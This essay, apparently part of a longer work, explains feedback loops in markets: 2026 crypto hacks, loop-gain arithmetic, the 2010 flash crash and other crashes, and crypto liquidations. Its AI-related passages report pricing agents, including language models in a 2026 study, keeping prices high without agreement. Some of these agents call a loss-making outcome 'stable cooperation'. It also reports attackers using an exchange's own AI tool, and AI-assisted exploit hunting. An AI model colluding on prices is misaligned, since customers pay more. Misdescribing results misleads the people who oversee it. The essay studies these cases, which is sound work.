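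Basis Desk's *Crypto Hacks Nearly Triple in 2026 as AI Accelerates Flaws* (2026) cites figures from Immunefi, which runs rewards programmes for people who report flaws. Immunefi counted losses of $8.84 billion from 377 incidents up to the end of November 2026, of which breaches of infrastructure and private keys caused $7.3 billion. Most of the total came from one theft of $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance on 29 October. Without that theft, losses were about $2.5 billion, close to the $2.51 billion that Francis (2026) gives for the whole of 2025 in *Crypto Hack Losses Triple in 2026*, and breaches of infrastructure and keys caused only about 40% of them. The claims that code flaws hardly matter and that losses have tripled therefore both depend on including the Binance theft.

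The Binance thieves got in through engineers' computers and did not need a flaw in a smart contract. According to The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026), they compromised one engineer's computer through a tampered download and another's through a fake job interview. They then used the second computer and one of the company's own AI tools to take control of the machines of two developers who worked on Binance's wallets.

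If AI makes flaws easier to find, the number of attacks should show it better than the amount of money lost. The Defiant's *Crypto Hacks Hit Record 212 Incidents in H1 2026* (2026) reported the highest count for any half-year, and TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* found that exploits of contract code drove most of the increase but accounted for only a small share of the money stolen. We would expect many small thefts if AI had made it worthwhile to attack targets that hold less money. But TRM, a company that traces stolen crypto, points to the growing number of DeFi projects, which would also produce more thefts. Defenders are finding more flaws too. Immunefi said AI had helped researchers find 37 critical ones in November.

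### AI's part in the attacks of April 2026

*DeFi Sets New Hack Record as April Logs 28 Exploits* (yyctrader, 2026) reports 28 attacks in April 2026, up from the previous monthly record of 15, with losses of $635.2 million. Two thefts made up 91% of the losses, and investigators linked both to North Korea. At the exchange Drift, which lost $285 million, the attackers spent months posing as a trading firm and tricked the people who controlled its security into signing transactions in advance. At Kelp DAO, which lost about $292 million, the attackers compromised servers that supplied data about transfers between blockchains, so the system accepted a fake transfer.

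About half of the 14 thefts over $1 million that Halborn lists exploited contract flaws, but those thefts together accounted for only about $29 million, less than 5% of the total. Seth Hallem said the answer to attacks like those on Drift and Kelp DAO "isn't more code audits". His view is more persuasive because his company, Certora, sells tools for checking code.

The evidence that AI helped with the two big thefts is weak. TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* (2026) said only that its analysts "have begun to speculate" that North Korean attackers were using AI for research and for deceiving people. Later accounts stated the claim more firmly. In yyctrader's article the attackers "appear to be" using AI, and The Next Web (2026) wrote that experts "believe" they used it to choose targets and design exploits. The claim is plausible because AI is good at background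 research and writing convincing messages, but North Korean groups were already stealing large sums this way before such AI existed.

The evidence that attackers used AI is somewhat stronger for the smaller thefts. An analyst known as DefiIgnas argued that they fit a pattern of attackers using AI to look for rarely updated contracts that held at least $100,000 and shared flaws with projects already hacked. One example was the Sweat Foundation's contract, whose main DeFi feature had gone seven months without an update. But the flaw at Euler had gone unnoticed for about as long before the 2023 theft, when AI models were much weaker. Stephen Ajayi of the security firm Hacken told DL News that he had seen identical attempts on many contracts at once. He considered this consistent with automation by AI, but an ordinary script could also make such attempts.

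Truebit, attacked earlier in the year, is one of the few suspected AI-assisted thefts that researchers have tested. Its code was over five years old, and several specialists suspected that AI had helped find the flaw. In Anthropic's later test, only Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 could exploit the flaw, and both came out after the attack. That makes it less likely that an AI agent carried out the theft alone, though a person may have used a weaker model to find the flaw and then worked out how to exploit it.

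## How a feedback loop runs away

In a liquidation cascade, forced sales push a falling price down further, while bargain hunters push it back up. Both reactions are feedback, which is amplifying if it pushes in the same direction as the original change and stabilising if it pushes the other way. Most markets have both kinds, and the outcome depends on their combined effect.

The loop gain, g, measures that strength. It is the size of each round's effect divided by that of the round before. Suppose bad news lowers a price by 2% and g is 0.6. The first round of reactions lowers the price by another 1.2% of its starting value, the second by 0.72%, the third by 0.43%, and so on. If s is the first shock and T is the total effect, then

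T = s + gs + g²s + g³s + …

Everything after the first term is g times the whole series, so T = s + gT, which gives

T = s ÷ (1 − g).

A 2% shock therefore becomes a 5% fall at g = 0.6 and a 20% fall at g = 0.9. Small differences in g matter most when it is close to one. Raising g from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the fall to 40%, while raising it from 0.10 to 0.15 hardly changes the total. If stabilising reactions are stronger, g is negative, and the same formula applies as long as g stays above −1. At g = −0.5, the price falls 2%, recovers 1%, slips 0.5%, and so on, ending about 1.3% down.

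At g = 1 the formula no longer applies, because every round adds another 2% and the total keeps growing. At g = 1.1, ten rounds add up to about 32%, and the tenth alone contributes 4.7%. The size of the first shock then hardly matters, since a smaller one needs only a few more rounds to do the same damage. The loop ends only when the forced sellers run out of assets or money, or when something outside interrupts it, such as a new buyer or a trading halt.

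### Forced selling in a thin market

For forced selling, g depends on leverage, price impact and the share of holders who are already at their limits. The trader from the introduction bought $5,000 of tokens with $1,000 of their own money, a leverage of 5. Suppose the lender requires the trader to keep leverage at or below 5, instead of liquidating the whole position at once. If the token falls 2%, the position is worth $4,900 and the trader's own money is down to $900, which supports a position of only $4,500. The trader has to sell $400 of tokens, or 8% of the original position. In general, a holder at a leverage limit L has to sell a share of the original position equal to (L − 1) times the percentage fall.

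Now suppose that such holders own a share f of all the tokens, and that selling 1% of all the tokens lowers the price by k%. Then

g = k × f × (L − 1).

With L = 5, f = 15% and k = 1, the 2% fall forces sales of 1.2% of all tokens, which lower the price by another 1.2%, so g is 0.6. If only k changes, a 2% shock has these effects:

| Price fall from selling 1% of all tokens (k) | Loop gain | Total fall |
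|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 0.60 | 5% |
| 1.25% | 0.75 | 8% |
| 1.5% | 0.90 | 20% |
| 1.6% | 0.96 | 50% |
| 1.75% | 1.05 | no limit within the loop |

The traders in the last row have borrowed no more than those in the first, but their market is less liquid. A loop can therefore be harmless for years and then run away when liquidity falls. While the market is liquid, anyone who studied past dips would find that forced selling made them somewhat worse, and might reasonably consider it a minor problem.

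Real markets differ from this formula, mostly in ways that make calm periods even more misleading. *Mathematical Modeling of Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2019) points out that a holder with a leverage limit sells nothing until losses reach a threshold and then sells in proportion to further losses. A small dip may therefore trigger no forced sales, while a larger one raises f as it brings more holders to their limits. Good times also prepare the way for forced sales. As *Taming the Basel Leverage Cycle* (2015) describes, rising prices make assets look safer and loosen the limits on borrowing, so investors buy more and push prices up further.

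Liquidity also tends to disappear when prices start to move. Fosset, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2019), in *Endogenous Liquidity Crises*, studied about seven months of trading in futures on the EURO STOXX, a European share index. After large price swings or strong trends, traders canceled more of their standing offers, and immediate orders used up more of those that remained. The thinner order book then made the next price move larger. In a simulated market with this feedback, a crisis was certain to come eventually if the feedback was stronger than a certain threshold, while a very large order book never emptied if it was weaker. They suggested that real crises are rare because markets sit just below the threshold or because the feedback varies and only occasionally crosses it. However, another version of their model produced occasional crises without either condition.

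The buyers may also be in trouble. *Price-mediated contagion with endogenous market liquidity* (Cao and Feinstein, 2023) models a system in which healthy banks supply the liquidity, so each bank that becomes distressed reduces the market's capacity to absorb the others' sales. In the formula, falling prices raise k.

One large trader can set off such a loop alone. Someone with a leverage of 9 loses everything if the tokens sell for an average of 11% less than their starting value. *A proposal for impact-adjusted valuation* (2012) calculates, using a standard estimate of price impact, that such a trader is ruined if selling the whole position would push the price down by more than about 17%. The trader's accounts would show nothing wrong before the first sale, because they value every token at the latest market price.

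### Can anyone measure the gain?

Researchers have tried to estimate something like g from market data, usually by fitting a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. Its "branching ratio", n, is the average number of events that one event directly triggers. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) explains that one outside event leads to a cluster of 1 ÷ (1 − n) events on average, the same formula as above. It estimates n at about 0.80 from data on the Chicago futures exchange CME, which implies an average cluster of five events.

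Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, found that n stayed close to one for price changes in S&P 500 futures throughout 1998–2011. Filimonov and Sornette had earlier found a lower ratio that rose over those years, and had attributed the rise to automated trading. When Hardiman and colleagues applied the earlier method, with its 30-minute windows, to artificial data with n fixed at one, they found a similar rise. Short windows miss slow reactions, and reactions had been getting faster, so the windows captured more of them over time. This evidence suggests that automation sped up the loop without making it stronger overall.

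But the value of n is uncertain. In *Event definition and the branching ratio*, Hyoeun Lee (2026) examined eight heavily traded American stocks and found that about half of the recorded changes in the best quotes were brief side effects of combining data from many exchanges. Including them roughly tripled the apparent triggering within one second. Even with clean data, the estimate of n depended on how much the researcher allowed outside activity to vary during the day.

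There is also some evidence that stress doesn't raise the gain. *Cross-product Modelling in Continuous Intraday Electricity Markets via Hawkes Processes* (2026) found a short-term electricity market close to the threshold in both calm and stressed periods, differing by only 0.0025. However, all these studies count events and largely ignore how far each one moves the price. Each order could trigger as many others as before but move the price further. An n of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that a 2% fall will grow to 10%, and I wouldn't use any of these estimates to decide how much leverage is safe.

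### The $23.7 million biology book

The gain is much easier to calculate when two programs follow fixed rules. In April 2011 a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology lab at Berkeley looked on Amazon for a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on how flies develop. Used copies started at $35.54, but the two new ones cost about $1.7 million and $2.2 million. Eisen watched the prices rise and worked out the rules, which he describes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of a rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's.

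Together these rules multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

in every round. Each increase was also about 27% larger than the one before, so the loop gain was about 1.27. Ten rounds are enough to get from $2.2 million to the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April.

Either rule would have been harmless against a rival with a fixed price. Profnath apparently wanted to be slightly cheaper than the competition. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't have the book and charged more to cover the cost of buying profnath's copy if a customer ordered one. Prices rose because the two multipliers had a product greater than 1. Against a rival who undercut by 0.17%, any markup above about 0.17% would have raised prices indefinitely. If both sellers had undercut, prices would have fallen instead.

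Forced selling ends when the positions run out, but this loop had no such limit because it needed no sales. Starting from around $135, it would have taken about 51 days to reach its peak. The sellers had plenty of time to notice, but neither program had a maximum price or any other check that would have alerted them. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody noticed, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97. That is again 1.2706 times profnath's price, so bordeebook's half of the loop was still running after the reset.

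### Agents that move together without a loop

Many agents selling at once can look like a runaway loop when they are only responding to the same news, which is called a common shock. Suppose 500 trading agents read a bad earnings report and all sell. The price may fall a long way, but if none of them reacts to the fall, the price stops falling once they have sold. To tell the two apart, imagine that the agents could see the news but not the price. In a common shock they would sell just as much, but a loop would end after the first round of selling. A common shock can also start a loop, as the fake Associated Press headline of 2013 may have done.

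Nobody can run that experiment on a real market, so researchers look for traces in the data. *Exogenous and Endogenous Price Jumps Belong to Different Dynamical Classes* (2021) found that jumps caused by news differ on average from self-excited jumps in the surrounding volatility and the preceding price trend. Sorting jumps by these differences largely reproduced the sorting based on a news feed. This method is useful for studying many jumps together but provides weaker evidence about any single crash.

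Delay produces a third pattern, in which prices swing back and forth. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that Australia's Gradient Institute wrote for the national government, gives a hypothetical example. A few companies sell nearly identical insurance or energy, and AI agents shop on behalf of the customers. When one company cuts its price slightly, many agents switch to it at once. It responds to the surge in demand by raising its price, so the agents all leave for whichever company is now cheapest, which then raises its price too.

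The example begins as a common shock, because the agents respond independently to the same price cut. It becomes a loop when the companies react and the agents react to that. Each step is a correction, so the feedback would be stabilising if it were weaker. If a tenth of the customers left an expensive company each week, it would have time to adjust its price before the rest decided. When they all leave together, the correction overshoots. In the formula, g is then either just above −1, so the swings die out slowly, or below −1, so they grow.

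Reid and colleagues suggest compulsory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction, to slow the loop and give people time to respond. But if every agent waited the same 24 hours, they would still all switch together, based on older prices. I think staggered delays would do more to reduce the swings.

### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Some feedback loops stabilize and still do harm. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated two sellers that set prices by Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. Each program could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the last price each seller had charged. It kept a table of estimated long-run profits for each choice, updated the table with the results, and tried prices at random less and less often. Nobody told the programs to cooperate,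 and they could communicate only through their prices.

The researchers measured the outcome as

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

so that 0 means full competition and 1 means that the sellers do as well as a single monopolist. Across a wide range of settings, Δ averaged between 0.70 and 0.90. If one seller cut its price, the other punished it by cutting too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. A price cut therefore set off reactions that undid it. This is stabilising feedback, but it stabilises a price that is bad for customers.

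Calvano and colleagues stress that high prices alone don't prove collusion, because programs might have failed to discover that a lower price would be more profitable. To test this, they removed the conditions that make punishment work. Programs without a memory earned only slightly more than competitive profits. When the researchers greatly reduced the weight the programs gave to future profits, Δ fell from over 0.8 to 0.16. These results are good evidence that the original programs had learned a strategy, although other researchers have since shown that too little experimentation can produce similar prices by mistake.

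A more practical objection is that the programs learned very slowly. With typical settings they needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, or more than 2,300 years at one price change a day. Calvano and colleagues noted that prices began to rise much earlier, but they left the question of speed open.

Language models are much quicker. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Jun Yeong Lee (2026) put four of them in charge of four competing firms, using cheap models from four companies with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. Most markets that settled did so within 30 rounds. Lee ran each combination 20 times. When all four firms used the same model, the average Δ was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT. GPT's Δ was negative because its prices wandered for all 200 rounds and usually ended up above the monopoly level, where so many customers left that profits fell,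 not because it competed hard.

Mixing models did not reliably restore competition. A market with two Claude and two Gemini firms reached 0.92, higher than either model reached on its own, while a market with one firm for each model averaged 0.02. Lee calls the high prices collusion, but the agents seldom enforced them. Once prices had settled, Claude and Gemini firms responded to a rival's new undercutting with a price cut only about one time in five. Under Calvano and colleagues' stricter definition, some of these agents may have just stopped looking for a better price rather than colluded.

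Real markets provide some evidence too. Assad and colleagues found that profit margins at German petrol stations rose where two local competitors both adopted pricing software, but not where only one did. Reid and colleagues put the rise at roughly 36% for markets with two or three stations. We would expect this pattern if the programs were reacting to each other, though it does not show what any program had learned. The software did not use language models.

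Whether this counts as a failure depends on whose standard applies. An owner who asked for the highest long-run profit got a working agent, but customers pay higher prices. In Lee's market, where each unit costs 1.00 to make, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Some of the harm benefits nobody, because the share of demand that goes unserved rises from about 2% to 24%. I would call this a failure of the market that the agents create together, even though each agent does its job. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, however, the outcome was a failure for sellers as well as customers. The firms stayed at their opening price of 3.00 and earned less than half of what they would have earned under competition, which the agents described as stable cooperation.

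Competition law mostly applies to people who make an agreement. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that the law therefore allows high prices that sellers reach without one, and asks whether regulators should restrict which algorithms sellers may use. According to *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026), many regulators have suggested banning either pricing algorithms or communication between them. A ban on communication would not have affected Calvano and colleagues' programs, which needed only to see each other's prices. Hiding prices would make it harder for the programs to punish each other's price cuts, but would also stop customers from comparing prices.

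## Automated selling in stock markets: 1987, 2007 and 2010

When a fall in share prices comes from a feedback loop of selling, prices should recover once the selling stops, because nothing has happened to the companies. People often use such loops to explain three episodes in American stock markets, in October 1987, August 2007 and May 2010. The explanation fits 2007 and 2010 better than 1987.

### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

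On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6%, its largest one-day percentage loss. Many people blamed portfolio insurance, a strategy that pension funds and other large investors used to limit their losses. An insured fund followed a formula for selling as the market fell, so that it would hold mostly cash by the time its value reached a chosen minimum. It usually sold index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index, because this was quicker and cheaper than selling hundreds of different shares. Computers calculated the sales, though people still placed many of the orders.

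The strategy makes sense for a single fund, which can expect to find a buyer near the latest price, but it works less well when many funds need buyers at once. The Brady report, which a presidential task force published in January 1988, estimated that insured funds held $60 billion to $90 billion of shares. A typical formula required them to sell more than 20% of a portfolio after a 10% fall in the market. A trader at a leverage limit of 3 would have to sell a similar proportion, although the insured funds had not borrowed anything.

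The selling spread between two markets. When insured funds sold futures in Chicago, the futures became cheap compared with the shares in the index. Arbitrageurs, who profit from such gaps, bought the futures and sold the shares in New York. Share prices fell, and the formulas called for more sales.

The market had already fallen about 10% from Wednesday to Friday of the previous week. According to the Brady report, the funds' formulas called for at least $12 billion of sales by then, but the funds had sold less than $4 billion. On Monday they sold about $4 billion of futures and nearly $2 billion of shares, roughly 15% of all sales in the two markets. They made over 40% of futures sales, excluding those by traders on the exchange floor, who mostly bought and resold within the day.

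It is doubtful that this was enough to cause a 22.6% fall. If insured funds held 3% of all shares and sold 2% of their holdings for each 1% fall, the loop gain was

g = k × 0.03 × 2 = 0.06k,

where k is again the percentage fall caused by selling 1% of all shares. For g to reach 0.9, k would have to be 15, which is hard to believe in a calm market. But Monday was not calm, and Gerard Gennotte and Hayne Leland suggested in 1990 why k might have been so high. Buyers could not tell whether the funds were selling because of a formula or because they knew something bad about the economy. If buyers suspected bad news, they would wait for a much lower price. In Gennotte and Leland's model, a modest amount of formula selling can cause a crash if nobody recognizes it, but does far less damage if the sellers announce it in advance. Leland had helped to invent portfolio insurance, so he had a reason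 to look for an explanation that did not rest on the strategy alone.

Richard Roll raised a different objection in 1988. He compared 23 national stock markets and found that 19 fell by more than 20% in October 1987, though few countries had much portfolio insurance. Some may have been reacting to New York, but several in Asia fell before New York opened on Monday, October 19.

The Dow regained more than half of Monday's loss over the next two days, as one would expect after forced selling. But it lost a good part of that gain a week later and took about two years to return to its earlier peak, so investors had apparently also decided that shares were too expensive. Portfolio insurance probably made the American crash worse, but it cannot explain the whole fall or the crashes elsewhere.

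### Quantitative funds in August 2007

In August 2007 the overall market moved much less, but a group of quantitative hedge funds had some of the worst days in their history. Their computer models picked some shares to buy and others to sell short, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. A fund with equal amounts on both sides should gain or lose little when the whole market moves, yet many such funds lost heavily at the same time from 7 to 9 August.

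Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo of MIT could not see what the funds owned, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same general kind. Each day it bought the previous day's worst-performing shares and sold short the best. It lost 6.85% in those three days and gained 5.92% on the Friday. A fund that bought $4 of shares and sold short another $4 for every dollar of its own money would have lost about 27% by Thursday evening. The strategy's average daily return had fallen by about 90% since 1995, so funds had to borrow more to earn what they had before.

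Khandani and Lo concluded that at least one large fund had closed its positions quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgages. It sold the shares it owned, which lowered their price, and bought back the shares it had sold short, which raised theirs. Other funds with similar positions lost money on both sides. Some then reached their own limits on losses or leverage and closed positions too, which added to the other funds' losses.

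A common shock seems unlikely to explain this, because the news would have had to be bad for the shares the funds owned, good for the ones they had bet against, and then have proved wrong by Friday. The rebound is therefore good evidence for temporary selling pressure. The simulation cannot identify the first seller or measure how much of the loss came from forced sales. In later work with transaction data, Khandani and Lo found signs that firms supplying liquidity had also pulled back, which would have increased the price impact of every sale.

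This loop took days, so people had time to intervene. Goldman Sachs and outside investors put $3 billion into one of Goldman's funds the following Monday. A fund that could hold its positions until Friday recovered much of its loss, while one that had to close them on Thursday did not.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, the Dow lost about 600 points in five minutes and regained most of the loss in the next twenty. Investigators could study the start of the crash closely because it began on a single futures exchange, whose records identify the account behind every trade. The main official source is a joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report at length and analyzes the same exchange records.

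Share prices had been falling all day because of worries about Greece's debts. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company, which the press identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures on the S&P 500 index, and the company was selling them to protect shares it owned against a further fall. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time".

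On most days, trading volume is a reasonable guide to how much a market can absorb. About 5,900 E-minis had traded per minute over the previous three days, and at that rate the program would have needed about two hours and twenty minutes, but on 6 May it finished in about 19 minutes.

The program sold so fast partly because other traders kept reselling its contracts. High-frequency traders, who use software to trade many times a second and seldom hold anything for long, bought some of the contracts and soon resold them, often to one another. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of the total, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The program's rule made it sell more in response to all this trading.

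This was a feedback loop in volume. If each contract the program sells leads to m contracts of trading in the next minute, the program then sells another 0.09m contracts, so the loop gain is 0.09m. It reaches one when m is about 11. The value of m is hard to determine because volume was also rising for other reasons, but a minimum price or minimum time for the sale would have limited the damage whatever m was.

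Meanwhile, *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), an SEC adviser's account of the investigation, reports that standing offers to buy E-minis fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to under 50,000 by mid-afternoon, 15,000 at 2:40 and about 1,000 within the next five minutes. The offers closest to the current price stayed fairly stable and the gap between bids and asks stayed small, so anyone watching only those offers would have missed most of the decline. In the final half second, sales of just 1,100 contracts lowered the price by 12.75 points, or more than 1%, according to CME Group, which runs the exchange.

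That drop triggered an automatic pause at 2:45:28. For five seconds traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then reopened with an auction, and the price began to recover, although the program still had more than half of its contracts to sell. So a shortage of buyers seems to have mattered more at that point than the amount of selling.

Individual shares were slower to recover. Many of the trading firms that had stopped buying them told Berman's colleagues that they had reached limits on their positions, risks or losses. Others suspected that their price data was wrong, which would have made trading unsafe, and did not necessarily want to trade even if it was right. Procter & Gamble's shares were down 23% one minute and 36% the next, then rose by more than 25% within five minutes. Berman was struck that there was not $25 million available in the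 whole market to buy the company's shares at a 23% discount.

With real bids gone, some sell orders reached "stub quotes", placeholder bids as low as a cent that market makers post when they do not want to trade. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices.

### The dispute over the cause

People have blamed the selling program, the high-frequency traders, the division of share trading among many exchanges, and Navinder Sarao, a trader in London who placed misleading orders. The sequence of events counts against some of these explanations:

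| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The selling program starts |
| 2:40 | Sarao's program cancels its orders |
| 2:41–2:45 | The E-mini falls about 3% in four minutes |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:47:15 | Procter & Gamble reaches its lowest price |
| 2:47:54 | Accenture trades at one cent |
| 2:51 | The selling program finishes |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is back near its earlier level |

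CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, denied that the selling program was to blame. It called the sales a genuine hedge and pointed out that they made up only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program ran. But the program was designed to make up 9% of volume, so its share would have been about the same in a healthy market or a collapsing one. Volume also counts a contract ten times if ten traders pass it on to each other, although the sale requires only one lasting buyer.

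According to Kirilenko and colleagues' figures, while prices were falling, investors who ended the day with large sales sold about 34,000 more contracts than investors who ended it with large purchases bought. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the same period. Without it, the two groups would have been almost in balance, assuming that everyone else had acted the same way. That is a big assumption, but the close match between the two figures makes the program the best candidate for the initial shock.

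The best argument against blaming the program is that it sold about 40,000 contracts after 2:45, while prices were rising. Berman says this made investigators hesitate at first, but they changed their minds after the CFTC studied how other traders had reacted and found that the program's effects took several minutes to spread. The data company Nanex also argued that the program only posted offers and waited for buyers, which would have put less pressure on the price. But Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen studied the program's orders and found that half were market orders, which sell at once at whatever price is available.

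High-frequency traders probably did not start the 2010 crash. Kirilenko and colleagues examined 16 such accounts and found that they adjusted their holdings to price changes in statistically the same way during the fall as in the three days before. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. Shortly before the trading pause, when very few bids remained, they aggressively sold about 2,000 contracts. An earlier version of the study, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues' *The Flash Crash* (2011), concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but that their responses made it worse.

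The final version puts less emphasis on high-frequency traders' part in worsening the crash, but its evidence is consistent with the earlier conclusion. On the normal days, these traders made about 34% of all aggressive sales, but 55% of those just before the price dropped a step. They quickly sold to the last buyers at the old price. This costs slower traders a little when there are plenty of bids, and could do much more harm when there are almost none. Berman similarly found that in the stock market these firms "did ride that wave down" without directly causing it, and that they used up about as much liquidity as they supplied.

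The division of trading among exchanges cannot explain the initial fall, because all E-minis trade in one place, but it better explains what happened to individual shares. The New York Stock Exchange automatically slowed trading in a share that moved too fast, but orders could go to other exchanges that kept trading and had fewer buyers. CME Group noted that Procter & Gamble kept falling in this way while futures were recovering. But CME had an interest in directing attention to the stock exchanges, and the firms that Berman's colleagues interviewed generally said they had stopped trading because of their own limits, not New York's slowdowns. Berman compared the result to a stadium where half the spectators stand and half sit. Regulators soon began to test pauses that would apply to a share on every exchange at once.

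Sarao's part became public only in 2015, when American authorities charged him with spoofing, which means placing orders to mislead other traders and canceling them before they trade. According to Hedgeweek's report on a later court order, on the day of the crash his program kept sell orders in the market worth at times $200 million or more, which made up 20% to 29% of all standing offers to sell E-minis. The program changed these orders over 81,000 times, and only 81 contracts traded. Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between buy and sell orders that day, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016).

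Sarao's orders may well have discouraged buyers, because a long queue of sell orders suggests that the price will fall. But his program canceled them at 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall, and canceling them should, if anything, have supported the price. He also admitted manipulating the market on at least eleven other days between 2010 and 2014 (CFTC's *Release Number 7480-16*), none of which is known for a similar crash. FindKnowDo's legal commentary *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case* reasonably objects that breaking the law on the day of the crash does not prove that he caused it. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) said only that his trades "may have contributed". Sarao avoided further time in prison because he helped the government identify other cheats.

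The dispute is easier to settle if one separates the initial shock from the strength of the feedback loop that amplified it. The selling program probably supplied most of the shock. The disappearance of bids, the high-frequency traders' quick resales and possibly Sarao's orders strengthened the loop. If either the program or the shortage of buyers had been absent, 6 May would probably have been just a bad afternoon for the market. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, was therefore right to write in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit", though he did not yet know about Sarao.

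### What a brief crash costs

Most of the trillion dollars that newspapers often cite for the flash crash was a brief fall in the market value of shares whose owners did not trade. The plunge hardly affected these owners unless they had borrowed against their shares. The Dow closed 347 points lower that day, but it had already been down about 300 before the plunge began.

The people who lost money had mostly sold near the bottom. Many were private customers with stop-loss orders, under which a broker automatically sells once the price falls to a set level. Customers use these orders to limit losses, but the sale price is usually not guaranteed. Someone whose order sold 100 shares of Procter & Gamble at the low of $39.37 received $3,937 and would have needed at least $980 more to buy them back five minutes later. Leveraged investors could lose in the same way if a lender sold their collateral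 at the bottom.

Exchanges canceled trades at least 60% away from the 2:40 price, so a customer who sold Accenture for a cent got the shares back. The Procter & Gamble customer did not, because a 36% fall was well short of the cutoff. Any cutoff excludes some sellers, but the exchanges announced this one only after the crash, so nobody could take it into account when trading. Canceling trades can also hurt firms that buy during a panic. A firm might buy a share at 65% below its earlier price and sell it at 40% below. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, the firm has to find another share to deliver, probably at a much higher price. A firm that fears this will be less willing to buy in the next crash, when its bids would be most useful.

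The damage to trust is harder to measure. In October, the Los Angeles Times (2010) reported that the crash had been partly blamed for slower trading in the months after it. Private investors withdrew money from American share funds that summer, but Europe's debt crisis was also getting worse, and many of them had lost heavily in 2008. Berman's interviews offer more direct evidence of lost trust among professionals, who stopped trading because they did not believe the prices on their screens.

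### Treasuries in 2014 and sterling in 2016

Two later episodes help show which parts of the 2010 explanation apply more widely. On 15 October 2014 the price of US government bonds (Treasuries) jumped and fell back within about twelve minutes, though no important news came out in that time. The yield on ten-year bonds dropped by 0.16 percentage points and then returned to roughly where it had been. Five US agencies investigated and found no single cause, and no order comparable to the 2010 sale of 75,000 E-minis.

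They did find that standing orders had thinned out well before the jump. Automated trading firms stayed in the market and accounted for more than half of the trading, but offered to trade smaller amounts, while many banks widened the gap between their bids and asks or withdrew. This supports Kirilenko and colleagues' view that fast traders keep trading in a crisis but can absorb only a limited amount. It also suggests that prices in a thin market can move sharply in either direction without an enormous order to start the move, since bond prices rose first.

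On 7 October 2016, shortly after midnight in London, the pound fell by about 9% against the dollar within minutes and soon regained much of the loss. The Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, investigated and again found several causes. Few people trade the pound at that hour, and some of those on duty had little experience trading it. Banks that had sold currency options probably had to sell pounds as the price fell to limit their losses, much as insured funds had sold shares in 1987.

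In 2010, trading paused for five seconds in the market where the selling had begun, and buyers used that time to return. The pause in sterling futures in 2016 seems to have had the opposite effect. CME's exchange halted the futures during the fall, but most trading in pounds takes place directly between banks and on other platforms, which stayed open. Some firms based their own prices on the futures, so they had less idea what a pound was worth once the futures stopped trading, and several withdrew while the market was still falling.

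## Forced selling in crypto markets

Crypto exchanges never close, and few pause trading when prices fall. Many also let customers take positions ten or more times as large as their own money. When a position loses too much, the exchange's software closes it within seconds, even if there are few buyers. On a bad day, this software sells billions of dollars of positions into a market that is already falling.

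### How an exchange closes a losing position

Traders do much of this borrowing through perpetual futures, contracts that follow a coin's price and have no expiry date. A "long" trader gains when the price rises, and a "short" trader gains when it falls. Every contract has one of each, so the winner's profit comes out of the loser's deposit, called margin. If the exchange waits until the margin has run out to close the losing position, there may be nothing left to pay the winner.

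Suppose a trader puts up $50,000 in margin to go long on 10 bitcoin at $50,000 each. The margin is gone if the price falls to $45,000, called the bankruptcy price. If the exchange requires margin of at least 2% of the position's value, its software takes over the position at about $45,918 and starts to sell. If the average sale price is $45,500, about $5,000 of the margin is left, which many exchanges put into an insurance fund. If the average is $44,000, the position has lost $10,000 more than the trader deposited, and the insurance fund pays the difference.

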